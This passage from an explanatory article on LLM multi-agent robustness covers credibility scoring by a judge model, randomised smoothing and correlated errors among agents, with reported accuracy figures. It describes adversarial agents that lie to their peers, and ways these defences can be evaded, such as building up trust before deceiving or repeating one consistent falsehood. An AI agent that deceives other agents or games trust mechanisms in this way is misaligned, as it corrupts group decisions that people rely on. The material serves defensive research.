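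Telling agents to be wary can help or harm, depending on the task. ResMAS generates instructions that warn agents about misleading answers, and these instructions made groups more resilient on problems where each agent could check the answers itself. In the number game, agents had nothing to check, and warning them made agreement less likely.

### Keeping a record of past answers

Ebrahimi and colleagues give each agent a credibility score that depends on its record. A stronger model, acting as judge, grades the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is then

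old score × (1 + η × contribution × r),

where η sets how quickly scores change. For example, with η = 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.6 to a completely wrong answer would drop to 0.47. A coordinator gives more weight to agents with higher scores.

In the main tests, three of the five agents were adversaries. Credibility scores raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 agents on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. They helped in nearly every other test, though in one they lowered accuracy by seven points. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed within two points of 31% with one to four adversaries, while a coordinator without the scores never exceeded 24%.

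A simple majority vote did better than credibility scores on the school mathematics problems, even though most of the agents were adversaries. The adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they too were less stubborn than the theory assumes.

Credibility scores are a suitable defense against an attacker that keeps the same targets. They would do little against the failures in ResMAS, where every agent is equally likely to fail in every round. Over time, all the agents would have similar records, so the scores couldn't show which one was failing now. An attacker that kept switching targets would cause the same problem. Even one that kept the same targets could let them build up good scores before making them lie.

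### Asking the same question many times

Randomised smoothing works better against intermittent errors. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents that try to agree on a number between 0 and 1. An agent asks each neighbour for its value several times, with slightly different random noise added to the neighbour's inputs each time. It discards the most extreme replies and averages the rest. It makes its own decision in the same way, and takes more samples if the first few vary a lot.

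Suppose that, under noise with standard deviation σ, the agent makes its most common decision with probability at least p₁ and any other with probability at most p₂. The most common decision then stays the same as long as the total change to its inputs is smaller than

(σ/2) × [Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.13. One neighbour could shift its value by that much, or four could each shift theirs by half as much, whether by accident or on purpose. The guarantee is for the decision an agent makes most often, however, while the method itself uses an average, which can differ.

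Hu and colleagues treat both lies and hallucinations as noise that repeated questions can filter out. This is reasonable for a model that occasionally makes something up, since most of its replies will still be sound. But a malicious agent can give the same false value every time, like the drone whose altimeter is stuck at 150 metres, so repeating the question only confirms the lie. If the lie is larger than the limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

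### Mistakes that agents share

Voting and filtering both rely on the agents not all being wrong at once. Suppose each of seven agents is wrong on 10% of questions, and a filter can handle up to two wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, three or more will be wrong on only 2.6% of questions. If all seven run the same model and make the same mistakes, they will all be wrong on 10% of questions, and no filter that compares their answers can help.

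Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case. For the version of their test that reads internal activity, they selected only questions that all six weaker agents got wrong. The classical theory can treat such agents as Byzantine, but the number of faulty agents then depends on the question, so a designer who sets F from the average error rate would set it too low.

A shared judge creates the same risk even if the agents differ. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced their judge with the much weaker Llama 3.2 (3B), the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 agents on school mathematics fell by 54%. The judge's mistakes distorted every agent's credibility score, even though no attacker had tampered with the judge.
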